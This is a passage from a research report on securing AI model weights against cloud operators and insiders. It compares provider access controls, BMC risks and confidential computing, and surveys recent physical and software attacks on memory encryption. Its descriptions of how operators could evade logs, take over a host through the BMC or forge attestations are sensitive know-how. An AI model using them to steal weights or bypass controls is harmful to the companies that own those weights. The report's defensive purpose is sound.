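Oracle warns that an operator with full (root) access could stop the audit logs from leaving the system. It keeps separate logs on the gateway machines that operators connect through, which partly makes up for this. Oracle tells customers to expect requests for full access when drivers or hardware have problems, or when a machine won't boot. Faults like these are common in large GPU clusters, so an AI company with a similar service might have to grant full access quite often.

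Oracle's controls apply only to people using a shell. The *Oracle Operator Access Control Configuration and Administration Guide* (Williams, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) says that the service neither restricts nor logs automated tools, even those that run as root. The logs also omit command output and anything an operator types inside certain Oracle tools. If a customer never sets up a policy, the default one permits all the access Oracle needs for diagnosis and maintenance.

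Oracle asks customers to answer requests within 15 minutes. If a slower answer leads to a disruption, Oracle may not count that disruption against its availability commitments. It suggests that customers who can't respond that quickly approve some kinds of access in advance. The software then creates the operator's account without anyone looking at the request. The time limits and logging still apply, but a dishonest operator no longer has to convince anyone. Customers therefore have a commercial reason to give up the second person's approval, which is the main difference between this arrangement and ordinary temporary access.

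Oracle is stricter than Google about emergencies. If Operator Access Control fails, Oracle's staff have no other way to open a remote shell. For equipment on a customer's premises, they have to travel to the site, where the customer's employees escort them to the machine.

### The digital escorts

A second person is useful only if they understand what they are looking at. The best-documented case where this understanding was missing is Microsoft's work for the US Defense Department. The department required people handling its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents, but Microsoft relied on engineers around the world, including in China. Officials raised the possibility of hiring Americans to maintain the systems, but a former Microsoft manager told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that this would have cost too much. From about 2016, Microsoft instead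 had Americans with security clearances, known as "digital escorts", supervise the foreign engineers.

ProPublica revealed the arrangement in July 2025. An engineer in China would open a ticket, and an escort in the United States would pick it up and join the engineer on a video call. The engineer sent commands, which the escort pasted into the government's system. One contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these interactions each month. The contractor had advertised a job starting at $18 an hour that required a security clearance, but specific technical skills were only "highly preferred".

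The escorts had more control than most approvers, because they entered every command themselves and could end the session. But many couldn't tell what the commands did. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one said. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said escorts would not know if a script with a name suggesting a server repair did something harmful. He also thought the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and that the escorts at least provided a recording and a witness.

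Microsoft replied that its global workers had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it trained escorts to protect sensitive data and prevent harm. It also said that the Lockbox process checked requests for safety, and that the company had other safeguards, including automated code reviews. Microsoft said that an employee in the United States carried out the Lockbox review, but declined to give further details of how the process worked in this case.

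ProPublica didn't find that any escorted engineer had attacked the government, but said it would be difficult to know whether one had. Its evidence about the escorts' skills comes largely from interviews, some of them anonymous. Erickson's account is hard to dismiss, though, because Erickson helped build the system and was partly defending it.

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the Defense Department's cloud systems that same month. In August the department sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern, demanded an outside audit and began its own investigation, according to the department's *Pentagon Halts Chinese Coders Affecting DOD Cloud Systems*. In September it banned staff in adversarial countries from working on its cloud systems. ProPublica reports that the new rules also require escorts to be technically qualified in the system they supervise, and require detailed logs of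 the commands run. In December 2025 President Trump signed a law that bars anyone based in China or other adversarial countries from the Pentagon's cloud systems.

The requirement for qualified escorts matters more for model weights than the engineers' location, which got most of the political attention. An operator anywhere can take a bribe, and an approver who doesn't understand the operator's commands will miss the theft. NIST had already recommended technically qualified escorts in its guidelines for maintenance inside restricted government offices.

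### Getting a real decision from the second person

Technical skill doesn't guarantee that an approver will refuse a bad request. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel able to turn down a manager, or someone standing over their desk, and that the system is of little value if people can't say no in practice. They suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, and having someone independent check a proportion of approvals.

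It is hard to find an approver who is both knowledgeable and independent. A teammate is likely to spot a strange command, but also to trust the person asking and want the repair finished. Microsoft's escorts worked for outside contractors and knew too little. A tenant's security staff have the strongest reason to protect the weights, and a dishonest operator can't easily recruit them through friendships at work. But they may know little about how the provider's hosts work, and Miller warns that badly targeted requests can cause alert fatigue.

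Barrett and colleagues say that someone who approves a single, well-defined command can be much more confident about its effects than someone who approves a broad grant of access. Someone approving shell access has to decide before seeing any commands, so even a competent and honest colleague could approve a genuine repair during which the operator also copies the weights.

The session log might reveal the theft later, but Barrett and colleagues say a knowledgeable insider can easily bypass many tools that record shell sessions. Even a complete transcript can be difficult to review.

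Approving each command separately would make this theft harder, since the operator would need to explain a command that copied memory to a file. But some legitimate repairs might also require such a command, because engineers often save a machine's memory to find out why a program crashed. On a server running a model, the saved file could contain the weights, and the approver would have to notice this and ask where the file was going.

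A provider can avoid much of the difficulty by offering only commands that can't expose a tenant's data, but that design would be close to AWS's. The two approaches still differ when fixing a fault requires a command that nobody anticipated. Google lets an engineer run it if a colleague approves, while AWS retires the machine or tries to reproduce the fault elsewhere. AWS's choice is safer for the weights, but how much it disrupts operations depends on how often such faults occur.

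Second approvals are more clearly useful against outsiders, since a thief who steals one operator's password can't approve their own request. But Barrett and colleagues point out that if all the staff use the same kind of workstation, an attacker who can break into one can probably break into a second and approve the request from there. To counter this, Google makes engineers confirm very risky operations on a separate, specially secured phone. This alone doesn't stop a dishonest engineer, who would confirm the request.

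## The case for operations staff with root and management-controller access

AWS built its own control cards so that its staff would never need to log in, and Google wrote its own software to control how engineers reach a server. Most GPU clouds are younger companies that install standard servers and have had less time to build such systems. A standard server comes with two tools for running it, a root login and a baseboard management controller (BMC). The companies' own documents only partly support the common assumption that operations staff at GPU clouds use both freely.

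### The arguments for the arrangement

GPU clouds usually begin their case with performance. CoreWeave's *Bare Metal Servers* argues that virtualisation often makes workloads slower and harder to observe and manage, and that a simpler software stack has fewer things that can go wrong. Lambda, another GPU cloud, says its largest customers have chosen bare metal. They include leading AI companies and quantitative traders, who want predictable hardware and direct control over firmware.

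Lambda also presents bare metal as more secure. It describes the hypervisor as third-party software between customers and their hardware, and says that companies running sensitive AI services don't want that layer. This is a reasonable point about conventional hypervisors. Eclypsium's *Revisiting Bare Metal Server Security in the Age of AI* agrees that removing the hypervisor removes the attacks aimed at it, but adds that security then depends more on physical and logical isolation.

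These are good reasons to do without a hypervisor, but they don't show that any employee needs root. AWS rents out bare-metal servers too, and it manages them without a staff login.

Fast repair is a better argument for staff access. CoreWeave says its staff sometimes log in to run low-level network diagnostics or to troubleshoot the program that connects each server to Kubernetes. An engineer with a shell can compare several misbehaving servers and test a theory that no maintenance command covers. Speed matters because one bad server can halt a training run that uses thousands of GPUs. CoreWeave says the full set of tests on a server taken out of service lasts about 48 hours, but it automatically supplies a replacement in the meantime, so the tenant doesn't have to wait for the original.

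New hardware strengthens the case, at least for a while. In *Before first boot*, Akesson, Zhang and Cruz-Albrecht (2026) write, from their work at the GPU cloud Crusoe, that hundreds of servers can arrive at a data centre in a week. Each one needs cabling, network addresses and a series of checks, and much of the industry does this by hand. A provider can write a safe command only for a fault it understands, so it has more need of skilled people with broad access when many of its machines are unfamiliar.

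Crusoe's experience suggests that this need shrinks as automation improves. *From the rack to ready* (Akesson and Panchasara, 2026) reports that the company's earlier tool for setting up servers succeeded about 30% of the time. Its replacement, which takes each server from the rack to a working hypervisor, succeeded at the first attempt for 98.5% of the servers in a deployment of 741.

GPU clouds can also argue that they have few customers and know them well. In the job advertisement *Bare Metal Support Engineer*, CoreWeave seeks someone who will learn customers' workloads in depth and coordinate remote troubleshooting with data centre technicians. In Asplund's interview *Lambda customer at Iambic Therapeutics on GPU infrastructure choices*, a machine learning leader at the drug company said it trained its models on Lambda's servers because of the price, the flexibility and a culture that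 suited start-ups, and ran them on AWS.

A close relationship with the cloud provider makes it easier for a tenant to ask who touched a server and why. It also means the provider's support engineer may know which machines hold the weights. Trust between the two companies does not stop an outsider who has stolen that engineer's credentials, and it may make a bribed engineer's requests look more natural.

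### Who can log in at CoreWeave

Among the large GPU clouds covered here, CoreWeave publishes the most detailed account of staff logins. Its *Support access management*, dated April 2026, states that employees have no standing access to customers' environments. Employees have to request temporary access, and CoreWeave says they can connect only through its corporate network on a device it monitors.

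If CoreWeave grants the request, the access can be very broad. For a physical server, employees typically ask to log in over SSH to an account with "sudo" rights, which normally let a user run commands as root. For a Kubernetes cluster, CoreWeave says they can request one of two roles. One lets them view most of the cluster but not its "secrets", the records where programs often keep passwords and keys, while the other gives them full control of the cluster. An employee with full control could probably reach the weights without logging in to a server, by reading the keys to the tenant's storage or starting a new program next to the model.

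Customers can require their own approval for each request, but they have to ask CoreWeave to turn this feature on. For other customers, CoreWeave doesn't say who approves or denies requests, so the approver could be the requester's teammate.

When a customer does turn the feature on, a request expires after two hours if nobody answers. CoreWeave may then send another or try to fix the problem without logging in, which suggests that some repairs don't require a login. Approved access lasts eight hours by default. CoreWeave doesn't count time spent waiting for approval as downtime under its service commitments, so a customer who answers slowly bears the consequences, much as Oracle's customers do. If the approval system itself fails and CoreWeave needs access immediately, it asks for written approval by Slack or email, which is safer than a break-glass route that an engineer can use alone.

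CoreWeave customers can receive a live record of requests and approvals, but they have to ask for the commands that an employee typed. CoreWeave takes up to a day to supply them, and a thief could have copied the weights by then.

CoreWeave would still have influence over the host without these logins, because it also maintains the operating system image and GPU drivers on its managed servers. Tenants can choose when to apply an update, or let CoreWeave's software prepare it automatically, but either way they run an operating system that CoreWeave built.

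### Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius

Lambda lets the tenant decide how much access its staff keep. Lambda's *Superclusters Security Overview* (2025) sets out three support models for clusters that serve a single customer:

| Support model | Who can log in to the servers |
| --- | --- |
| Physical only | The tenant has root. Lambda has no standing access, but the tenant can grant it for a limited time. |
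| Managed | The tenant has root. Lambda keeps limited access, which the tenant can revoke at any time. |
| Managed Kubernetes | Lambda alone manages the servers. The tenant works through Kubernetes and has no direct SSH login. |

The physical-only model shows that a GPU cloud can run a business without its staff logging in to customers' servers. Lambda fixes broken hardware when the customer opens a ticket and takes no action on its own initiative. However, the customer must maintain the operating system, apply security patches and watch the logs. A customer that doesn't want this work can buy managed Kubernetes, but then Lambda's staff can log in to the servers and the customer can't.

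Lambda says that under the managed model it never acts on a cluster without notice and permission, and that it gives customers audit logs of its actions. This is a promise about conduct, since Lambda's staff would still hold working credentials between approved tasks.

Crusoe's position is different because its customers mostly rent virtual machines. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests GPU clouds, reports in *ClusterMAX 2.0* that Crusoe builds all its infrastructure on virtual machines, even the large NVIDIA racks that link 72 GPUs. Crusoe therefore controls the host beneath each tenant's virtual machine, and anyone with root on that host could probably read the tenant's memory.

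Some Crusoe employees can log in to production servers. Crusoe's *Data Processing and Security Terms* promises that only a limited number of authorised staff have access, that they use SSH certificates and security keys, and that Crusoe logs their access. Software tracks approvals for granting or changing access rights, but Crusoe doesn't promise a fresh approval for each session, so an approved employee may have standing access.

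A job advertisement from mid-2026 supports this. Crusoe offered up to $330,000 a year, plus bonus and stock, for a *Principal Infrastructure Security Engineer* to design just-in-time access and eliminate permanent credentials across its infrastructure. The company presumably still had some permanent credentials then. It wanted someone with long experience at a company such as AWS, Google or Microsoft, or in specialised high-performance computing. The work would bring Crusoe's practices closer to those of the hyperscalers.

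Crusoe has also given tenants more control over stored data. *Customer-Managed Keys for AWS KMS on Crusoe Cloud* (Kannan, Jensen and Liang, 2026) describes a new option in which the encryption key stays in the tenant's AWS account and Crusoe can use it only while the tenant allows it. A tenant who suspected a theft could cut off access to encrypted storage. The option can't protect weights that a running server has already decrypted.

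Nebius also runs its customers' work in virtual machines. According to SemiAnalysis, the customer has access to one Kubernetes cluster, which is managed by a second cluster that only Nebius can access. Somebody at Nebius must therefore be able to administer the layer underneath the tenant. In 2024 Nebius AI, as the company then called its cloud, said that staff had access only to what they needed for their duties, but its *Key security principles* describes using a cloud without trusting the provider as impossible.

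Smaller GPU clouds may follow the design NVIDIA recommends to its partners. In NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the cloud's operator controls everything from the building up to the host's operating system, and the tenant's software runs in containers on top. A provider that adopted this design without adding its own restrictions would have root on every host. In *Most Neoclouds Suck at Security*, SemiAnalysis criticizes how the industry secures its systems.

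Among GPU cloud providers, CoreWeave staff can get root access on request, and Lambda staff have it under some contracts. At Crusoe and Nebius, staff root access is a fair inference from the design. It is harder to establish that a whole operations team has standing root access, and CoreWeave denies that its employees have standing access.

### When the AI company runs the host software

An AI company with enough engineers can rent bare metal and run the host software itself. Lambda says the largest AI organisations operate their own clouds and want Lambda's hardware to fit into them.

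OpenAI has this kind of agreement with CoreWeave. In May 2025 the two companies signed CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* for bare-metal servers, and CoreWeave later filed a redacted copy with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI controls the software environment on the servers and is responsible for securing it. CoreWeave maintains the equipment, and its technicians make hands-on repairs in response to tickets.

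CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI bars it from accessing OpenAI's data except to comply with the law or a binding official demand, and it must notify OpenAI in writing first. It can collect measurements such as uptime and error rates if nobody could use them to discover OpenAI's data. The agreement also gives OpenAI a right that a smaller customer would struggle to negotiate, which is to test CoreWeave's systems for weaknesses, as long as it takes reasonable care and shares the results with CoreWeave.

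Meta's earlier contract is looser. Under CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023, CoreWeave may access Meta's data "as necessary to provide the Services", which could easily include repairs. The difference may be because the Meta contract covers more than bare metal, and CoreWeave can hardly run software for a customer without some access to it.

Neither contract settles what an individual CoreWeave employee can do. Both refer to detailed security standards that the published copies omit, and the main text of each doesn't mention BMCs. Under OpenAI's arrangement, OpenAI maintains the operating system, which removes the usual reason for CoreWeave's staff to have accounts on the host. They can replace a faulty part without OpenAI's passwords, but they still maintain the hardware.

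When an AI company runs the host software itself, some of the risk also moves to its own administrators, who then hold root on servers that contain its weights. That may be worthwhile for OpenAI, which has to vet and monitor those people anyway. But a start-up with five engineers might make more mistakes securing a cluster than a careful provider would.

### What a BMC can do

A tenant can change every password on a bare-metal server and remove every account that belongs to the provider, and the provider can still control the machine through its BMC. Cisco's setup guide for its UCS C880A M8, a GPU server, covers the usual functions:

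- **Remote console.** An administrator uses the server's screen, keyboard and mouse from elsewhere.
- **Virtual media.** The BMC presents a file on the administrator's computer to the server as though it were a disk plugged into the machine. Administrators use this to install an operating system without visiting the data centre.
- **Power and boot control.** An administrator can switch the server on or off and choose what it starts from next, such as a local drive, the network or virtual media.
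- **Firmware updates.** The BMC can replace the firmware on the main board and, on many servers, on other components.
- **Monitoring.** The BMC reports temperatures, faults and the parts installed, and can send alerts when something fails.

Providers with thousands of servers rarely operate these functions by hand on each machine. Their software sends commands to the BMCs through a standard interface, usually IPMI or Redfish. IPMI is older, and one known weakness is that its login process can give an attacker a scrambled copy of a password, which the attacker can use to check guesses. Redfish uses ordinary web technology, including encrypted connections, and gives more detailed information about modern hardware. Red Hat's *Configuring the Bare Metal Provisioning service* tells administrators to use Redfish instead of IPMI because of security concerns. IPMI is still in use, though, and NVIDIA's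 *Control Plane Node Entries* gives instructions for managing servers through either interface.

Providers say less about who may use the BMC than about who may log in to the host:

| Provider | What it documents | What remains inferred or unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoreWeave | It updates firmware and repairs hardware. | It almost certainly controls the BMCs. Its rules on support access list Kubernetes and SSH, so a tenant's approval may not be needed for a BMC session. |
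| Lambda, bare-metal instances | It operates the BMC to monitor hardware, control booting and make repairs. | It doesn't explain which employees can do this or who approves it. |
| Lambda, private clusters | It sets secure BMC passwords before delivery. | It doesn't say who holds them after the tenant takes over. |
| Crusoe | It stores the BMC credentials that vendors supply and reads hardware details over Redfish. | Some employees can probably obtain the credentials, but Crusoe doesn't say how many. |

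According to DigitalOcean's *Bare Metal GPUs Limits*, tenants get a whole server with eight GPUs but no direct IPMI access, so DigitalOcean presumably keeps access to the management controller (BMC) for itself.

This gap matters for Lambda's physical-only model. Lambda promises to keep no "logical access" to the cluster after handover, which ought to include the BMCs. If it does, the tenant has an unusually strong arrangement. But if Lambda's staff keep the BMC passwords to diagnose broken hardware, they could use them to regain root access after giving up their root login.

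### How control of the BMC becomes control of the host

The remote console shows an operator the same login prompt that someone standing at the server would see, so getting root that way still requires a password. The danger is that the operator can also choose what the server starts. Someone who restarts it into an operating system of their own choosing has root in that system and can read or change any unencrypted data on the server's drives.

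A restart stops the model and normally clears its weights from GPU memory. The operator would then have to find a saved copy on the local drives, or alter the tenant's software and wait for the server to load the weights again. Encrypted drives make both much harder, unless the server automatically releases the key to whatever software starts up.

Changes to firmware are harder to detect. Motherboard firmware runs before the operating system and can interfere with the protections the operating system relies on. Reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove the changes.

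Tenants can notice an unexpected restart because it interrupts their work and leaves a gap in their logs. But hardware faults are frequent in large clusters, so a tenant may not investigate one more restart, especially if the provider has already opened a repair ticket for the server.

On Lambda's bare-metal instances, the data processing unit (DPU) supplies the disk that the server boots from. Lambda runs the DPU in a mode that stops the tenant's operating system from interfering with it. Anyone at Lambda who could change that disk could also affect what the host runs, even if Lambda removed every employee's BMC password.

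Lambda gives tenants direct access to the server's trusted platform module, which can record what software the machine started with. A tenant can refuse to load weights, or to release the key to an encrypted drive, unless the record matches what it expects. This would catch many attempts to substitute the operating system. It works only if the tenant sets up the checks properly and the first piece of firmware makes an accurate record, so an attacker who controls firmware updates is very dangerous.

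### Protecting the BMC

The basic defence is to keep BMCs off any network that tenants or the public can reach. In Lambda's private clusters, a separate management network connects the BMCs, DPUs and power equipment, and a dedicated firewall separates it from the network that carries the tenant's ordinary traffic. A smaller backup network lets staff reach the main switches and firewalls during an outage. Lambda doesn't allow general traffic on this backup network because that could open another route to the BMCs.

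An isolated network protects well against outsiders, who would have to break into it before they could exploit a flaw in a BMC, but much less against operators, who need access to it to do their jobs. NVIDIA's design has the same limitation. In NVIDIA's *Networking Solutions*, the DPU treats the tenant's server as untrusted and separates it from the data centre's network. This protects the provider and its other customers from a malicious tenant, but the provider still controls the DPU.

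Credentials that last for a single session would address the risk from operators more directly. A BMC often arrives with a preset password, and Akesson and colleagues describe uploading these vendor credentials to Crusoe's inventory before a server can go into use. If a provider doesn't change a password for years, anyone who copies it can use it throughout that time, even after leaving the company. Software could instead create a credential for each repair and cancel it afterwards. The log would then show who used the BMC, which it can't do when administrators share a password. Crusoe's job advertisement covers both temporary credentials and tighter control of BMC administration.

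Signed firmware stops an operator from installing a modified version, because the component accepts only code with the manufacturer's signature. Signing doesn't protect against mistakes in the manufacturer's own code. An operator might also reinstall an old version that has a valid signature and a known flaw, unless the component blocks downgrades. Providers therefore need to keep firmware current as well as signed. CoreWeave's *Node lifecycle* includes firmware updates among the steps before a server enters production, and Lambda delivers its servers with the latest versions it has validated.

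The last defence is cleaning a server before the next tenant arrives. Red Hat's *Bare Metal Provisioning* describes software that cleans a machine when a customer gives it up. Lambda wipes every drive at the end of a private cluster contract, following a US government standard, and has a contractor destroy drives that fail. Wiping the drives protects weights a tenant has left behind, but it doesn't remove malicious code from the BMC, which keeps its firmware in a separate memory chip. Even a firmware update may fail to remove the code, because a compromised BMC could report a successful update without installing it. It is more reliable to have a separate trusted component check the firmware before the server starts, as the Nitro Controller does at AWS.

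GPU clouds could restrict staff access further with the equipment they already have. Lambda notes that every modern NVIDIA GPU server contains a DPU and a BMC, and it has used them to let customers start and manage bare-metal servers through software commands. Crusoe's software already reads hardware details from the BMC and checks each server automatically. Either company could restrict the BMC credentials to its software and give employees a short list of commands for restarting servers and reading their health. It would still need a plan for repairs that those commands couldn't handle, but standard servers don't in themselves justify giving staff unrestricted access.

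## The case for encrypting tenant memory against the host operator

A GPU cloud whose staff need root access could let them keep it but stop them from using it to read weights. Confidential computing is designed to do this by having the main processor encrypt a tenant's memory with keys that the host's operating system and hypervisor never hold.

Supporters of memory encryption point out that the other arrangements all require the tenant to trust somebody. AWS's tenants trust that AWS built the system it describes, and a second approver helps only if they understand the request. Pattern Labs and Anthropic instead assume that the attacker already controls the host, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. A design that keeps the weights secret under that assumption protects them equally well against a bribed operator, an operator acting under threat and an outsider with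 a stolen password. It should protect them even if the provider's own managers want the weights.

### How a protected GPU job starts

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are processor features that create confidential virtual machines, whose memory the host can't read. NVIDIA's confidential mode extends this protection to the GPU. A job starts roughly as follows, based on the design in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper and the account in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026).

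1. The AI company encrypts its weights and uploads them to cloud storage. It keeps the key in a key management service, which is a system that stores keys and decides who may use them.
2. The provider's host starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor measures the software as it loads, producing a fingerprint that would change if anyone altered that software.
3. The GPU starts in confidential mode. It blocks outside access to its protected memory and switches off debugging features that could reveal the contents.
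4. The processor and the GPU each produce an attestation, a signed report that a remote party can check. The processor's report contains the fingerprint, and the GPU's report confirms that it is a genuine NVIDIA chip in confidential mode.
5. The virtual machine creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. It sends the public key to the key management service inside the signed report.
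6. If the reports match what the AI company expects, the service encrypts the weights' key with the public key and sends it back. An operator who intercepts the reply can't use it, because the private key never leaves the virtual machine.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and encrypts them again for the journey to the GPU, which decrypts them on arrival.

The GPU doesn't encrypt the weights in its own memory. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), it relies on a firewall that blocks outside access. This lets the GPU calculate at nearly full speed, but the weights are only as safe as the firewall. Outsiders have trouble checking the firewall because NVIDIA publishes few specifications and the design is proprietary, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) points out.

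The protection depends on where the key service runs. The cloud provider's own service is the most convenient, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that using it breaks the guarantee, because the provider could bypass the service's rules and decrypt the weights. Crusoe lets tenants keep keys in their own AWS accounts, but this doesn't solve the problem because Crusoe can still use the key. An AI company could run the service on its own machines, though it is difficult to build one that checks attestations correctly. It could also run the service inside a confidential virtual machine, so that the key never exists outside it.

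The AI company also has to keep its list of acceptable software up to date. If it fixes a flaw in its model-loading program but the key service still accepts the old version, an attacker can start the old version, exploit the flaw and take the weights.

### What root and BMC access can still do

Operators keep all their power to disrupt the job. They should lose the ability to read it.

| What the operator does | What happens to a confidential job |
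| --- | --- |
| Copies the virtual machine's memory as root | The operator gets encrypted data. |
| Tries to read GPU memory from the host | The GPU's firewall blocks the attempt. |
| Copies the stored weights | The operator gets files they can't decrypt, but could keep them in case the key leaks later. |
| Restarts the server through the BMC | The job stops, and the virtual machine has to pass attestation again before it can load the weights. |
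| Changes the tenant's software before it starts | The fingerprint no longer matches, so the key service refuses to release the key. |
| Switches the server off or deletes the virtual machine | The job stops and the tenant loses any unsaved work. |

The host can still learn something about an encrypted virtual machine by observing it from outside. AMD's security notice *TDXRay* describes research in which a host traced which small blocks of memory an Intel confidential virtual machine was using. AMD regards this type of leak as known and outside the protection its own product promises. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that recovered model weights from patterns in encrypted data. A large model is a harder target for this kind of attack because most of its computation runs on the GPU, where its weights stay.

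Confidential computing also weakens the main argument for giving operators root access, that they need it to diagnose faults. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiling software can't trace a GPU's work in confidential mode and that some GPU timers become unreliable. NVIDIA designed it this way because detailed timings can reveal secrets. An operator with root could still check the host's health or replace a part, but the tenant would have to investigate anything that went wrong inside the job.

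### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

NVIDIA's first GPU with a confidential mode was the Hopper-generation H100, which shipped in 2023. NVIDIA's release notes describe a mode that gives each confidential virtual machine one GPU. For larger models, a separate mode gives a single tenant all the GPUs in a server. Yin and Wang explain that this second mode treats the links between the GPUs as private because no other tenant uses them.

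Blackwell GPUs encrypt traffic on the links between them. A provider can divide an eight-GPU server into protected groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Yin and Wang ran two tenants side by side on a B300 server, each with two GPUs, and each tenant could see only its own GPUs. However, the provider's software still sets the routes between GPUs, and the tenant's attestation doesn't cover that software. A tenant with several GPUs therefore has to trust host software that a tenant with one GPU doesn't need.

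The newest generation, Rubin, extends the protection to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection between its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA announced it in January 2026 and expected partners to offer it from the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). A single rack could hold almost any current model, which removes one of the main obstacles to running the largest models with this protection.

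Training is harder to protect because a large run spans many racks. Asad and Grunseid say that confidential mode makes traffic between servers harder to handle, but they did not measure that traffic.

Google Cloud offers confidential virtual machines with H100 GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). NVIDIA lists Microsoft's Azure hypervisor among those that support the eight-GPU Hopper mode. AWS's version, Nitro Enclaves, depends on the Nitro System, so the tenant still has to trust AWS's design.

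The position at GPU clouds is less clear. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names CoreWeave and Lambda among the first companies to adopt Rubin, but they could rent out the racks without turning on confidential mode. Confidential mode also needs a virtual machine, and both companies prefer bare metal. A tenant with enough engineers could create its own confidential virtual machines on a bare-metal server, which would give it some protection from whoever controls the BMC. Crusoe and Nebius already run their customers' work in virtual machines, so they may have less to change.

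An AI company that uses several kinds of chip may not be able to use confidential computing on all of them. The Substack writer elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's AI chips, called TPUs, don't yet support it. Anthropic runs its models on TPUs, AWS's chips and NVIDIA's GPUs. A thief would choose the least protected copy of the weights, so using confidential mode only on the NVIDIA machines would do little to prevent theft.

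### How much speed it costs

Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead of confidential mode by running the same models with it on and off on a server with Intel processors and eight Blackwell B200 GPUs.

| Job | Speed lost |
| --- | --- |
| Serving a 72-billion-parameter model on one GPU, with modified software | Under 1% in most tests |
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
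| Serving the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Serving an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, with unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

With memory encryption, the GPU calculates as fast as before, but each instruction that the main processor sends to it takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the software sent about 185 instructions for each step of generating text, which added about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by bundling the instructions. The delay in training is harder to avoid because the GPUs constantly exchange data and have to encrypt all of it. This would add at least nine days to a 90-day training run.

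Yin and Wang found larger losses on their B300 server. With default settings, text generation slowed by 13% to 27% in most of their tests. Changing one setting recovered more than half of the loss for one model. Loading a 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds with the standard software, but they cut this to about 8 seconds by redesigning the loader. They measured a loss of only about 10% with the same software on a slower GPU. Communication delays stay about the same as GPUs get faster, so the percentage loss could rise again with Rubin unless NVIDIA improves the connection.

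Both pairs of researchers work at companies with an interest in confidential computing, and Yin and Wang's figures mostly come from single runs. Even so, both pairs found that the GPU's calculations barely slow down and that most of the performance loss in serving models comes from software that engineers can change. An AI company that can modify its own software could probably serve a model with a performance loss of a few percent, which is small compared with the value of the weights, but the loss in training is harder to dismiss.

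### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the processors' memory encryption. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket.

The first two attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a module that cost less than 50 euros. On Intel systems, it let an attacker read a protected program's data or insert their own, and on AMD systems, it let them plant a backdoor in a confidential virtual machine (The Hacker News, 2025). WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, was a passive attack that recovered secrets by observing encrypted data on its way to memory. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the two devices at $50 to $1,000.

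The WireTap team then attacked DDR5, the memory in current servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their interposer for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. An earlier estimate for this kind of setup was about $170,000. The attacker also has to control the host's operating system, and the attack takes about three minutes (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*).

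These attacks exploit a shortcut that chip designers took to make encryption fast enough for large memories. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so an attacker can recognise repeated values without knowing the key. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't fix this in existing processors with an update.

Chuang and colleagues used this to extract an up-to-date Intel processor's attestation key. With that key, they could sign a false report on any computer. They also passed off another machine's NVIDIA attestation as their own, which let them run AI jobs that appeared protected but weren't.

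The manufacturers did not dispute that the attacks work. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD says in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that, for the same reason, it plans no fix for an attack of the same type as Battering RAM. Chuang and colleagues conclude that users of confidential computing "must ensure they trust their cloud", even though the technology is supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

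### New attacks in 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a more powerful attack on DDR5. It uses an interposer, whose parts cost $159 excluding labour and research, to make the memory ignore selected updates, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. The attacker needs one brief visit to fit the interposer. If they control the host, they can do everything else through software.

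On Intel's TDX, the researchers switched another tenant's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory unencrypted and then restored the original settings. The tenant would not have noticed. An optional, stronger protection mode prevents this theft, but an attacker can still make their own malicious virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one, which could be enough to obtain the key that decrypts the weights.

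Other attacks need no physical access. Fabricked, which Tom's Hardware reported on, worked every time and let a malicious host read and change the memory of AMD confidential virtual machines and forge their attestations. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a second attack with similar results. Both attacks interfere with how the processor routes memory traffic while it sets up its protections. An operator with root and BMC access is well placed to do this, so these attacks undermine the central promise of confidential computing more directly than an interposer does.

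Manufacturers can often fix this kind of flaw with an update. A tenant can then refuse to release its key to a machine that lacks the update, but this check won't always work. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's older Milan processors. An attacker with that secret could make an outdated machine appear up to date.

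Another weakness is in the connection between the tenant and the machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed how an attacker can divert a connection to a compromised machine after the user has checked a genuine one. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Part of the problem is that attestation identifies a machine's software but not its location.

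### When the insider works in the data centre

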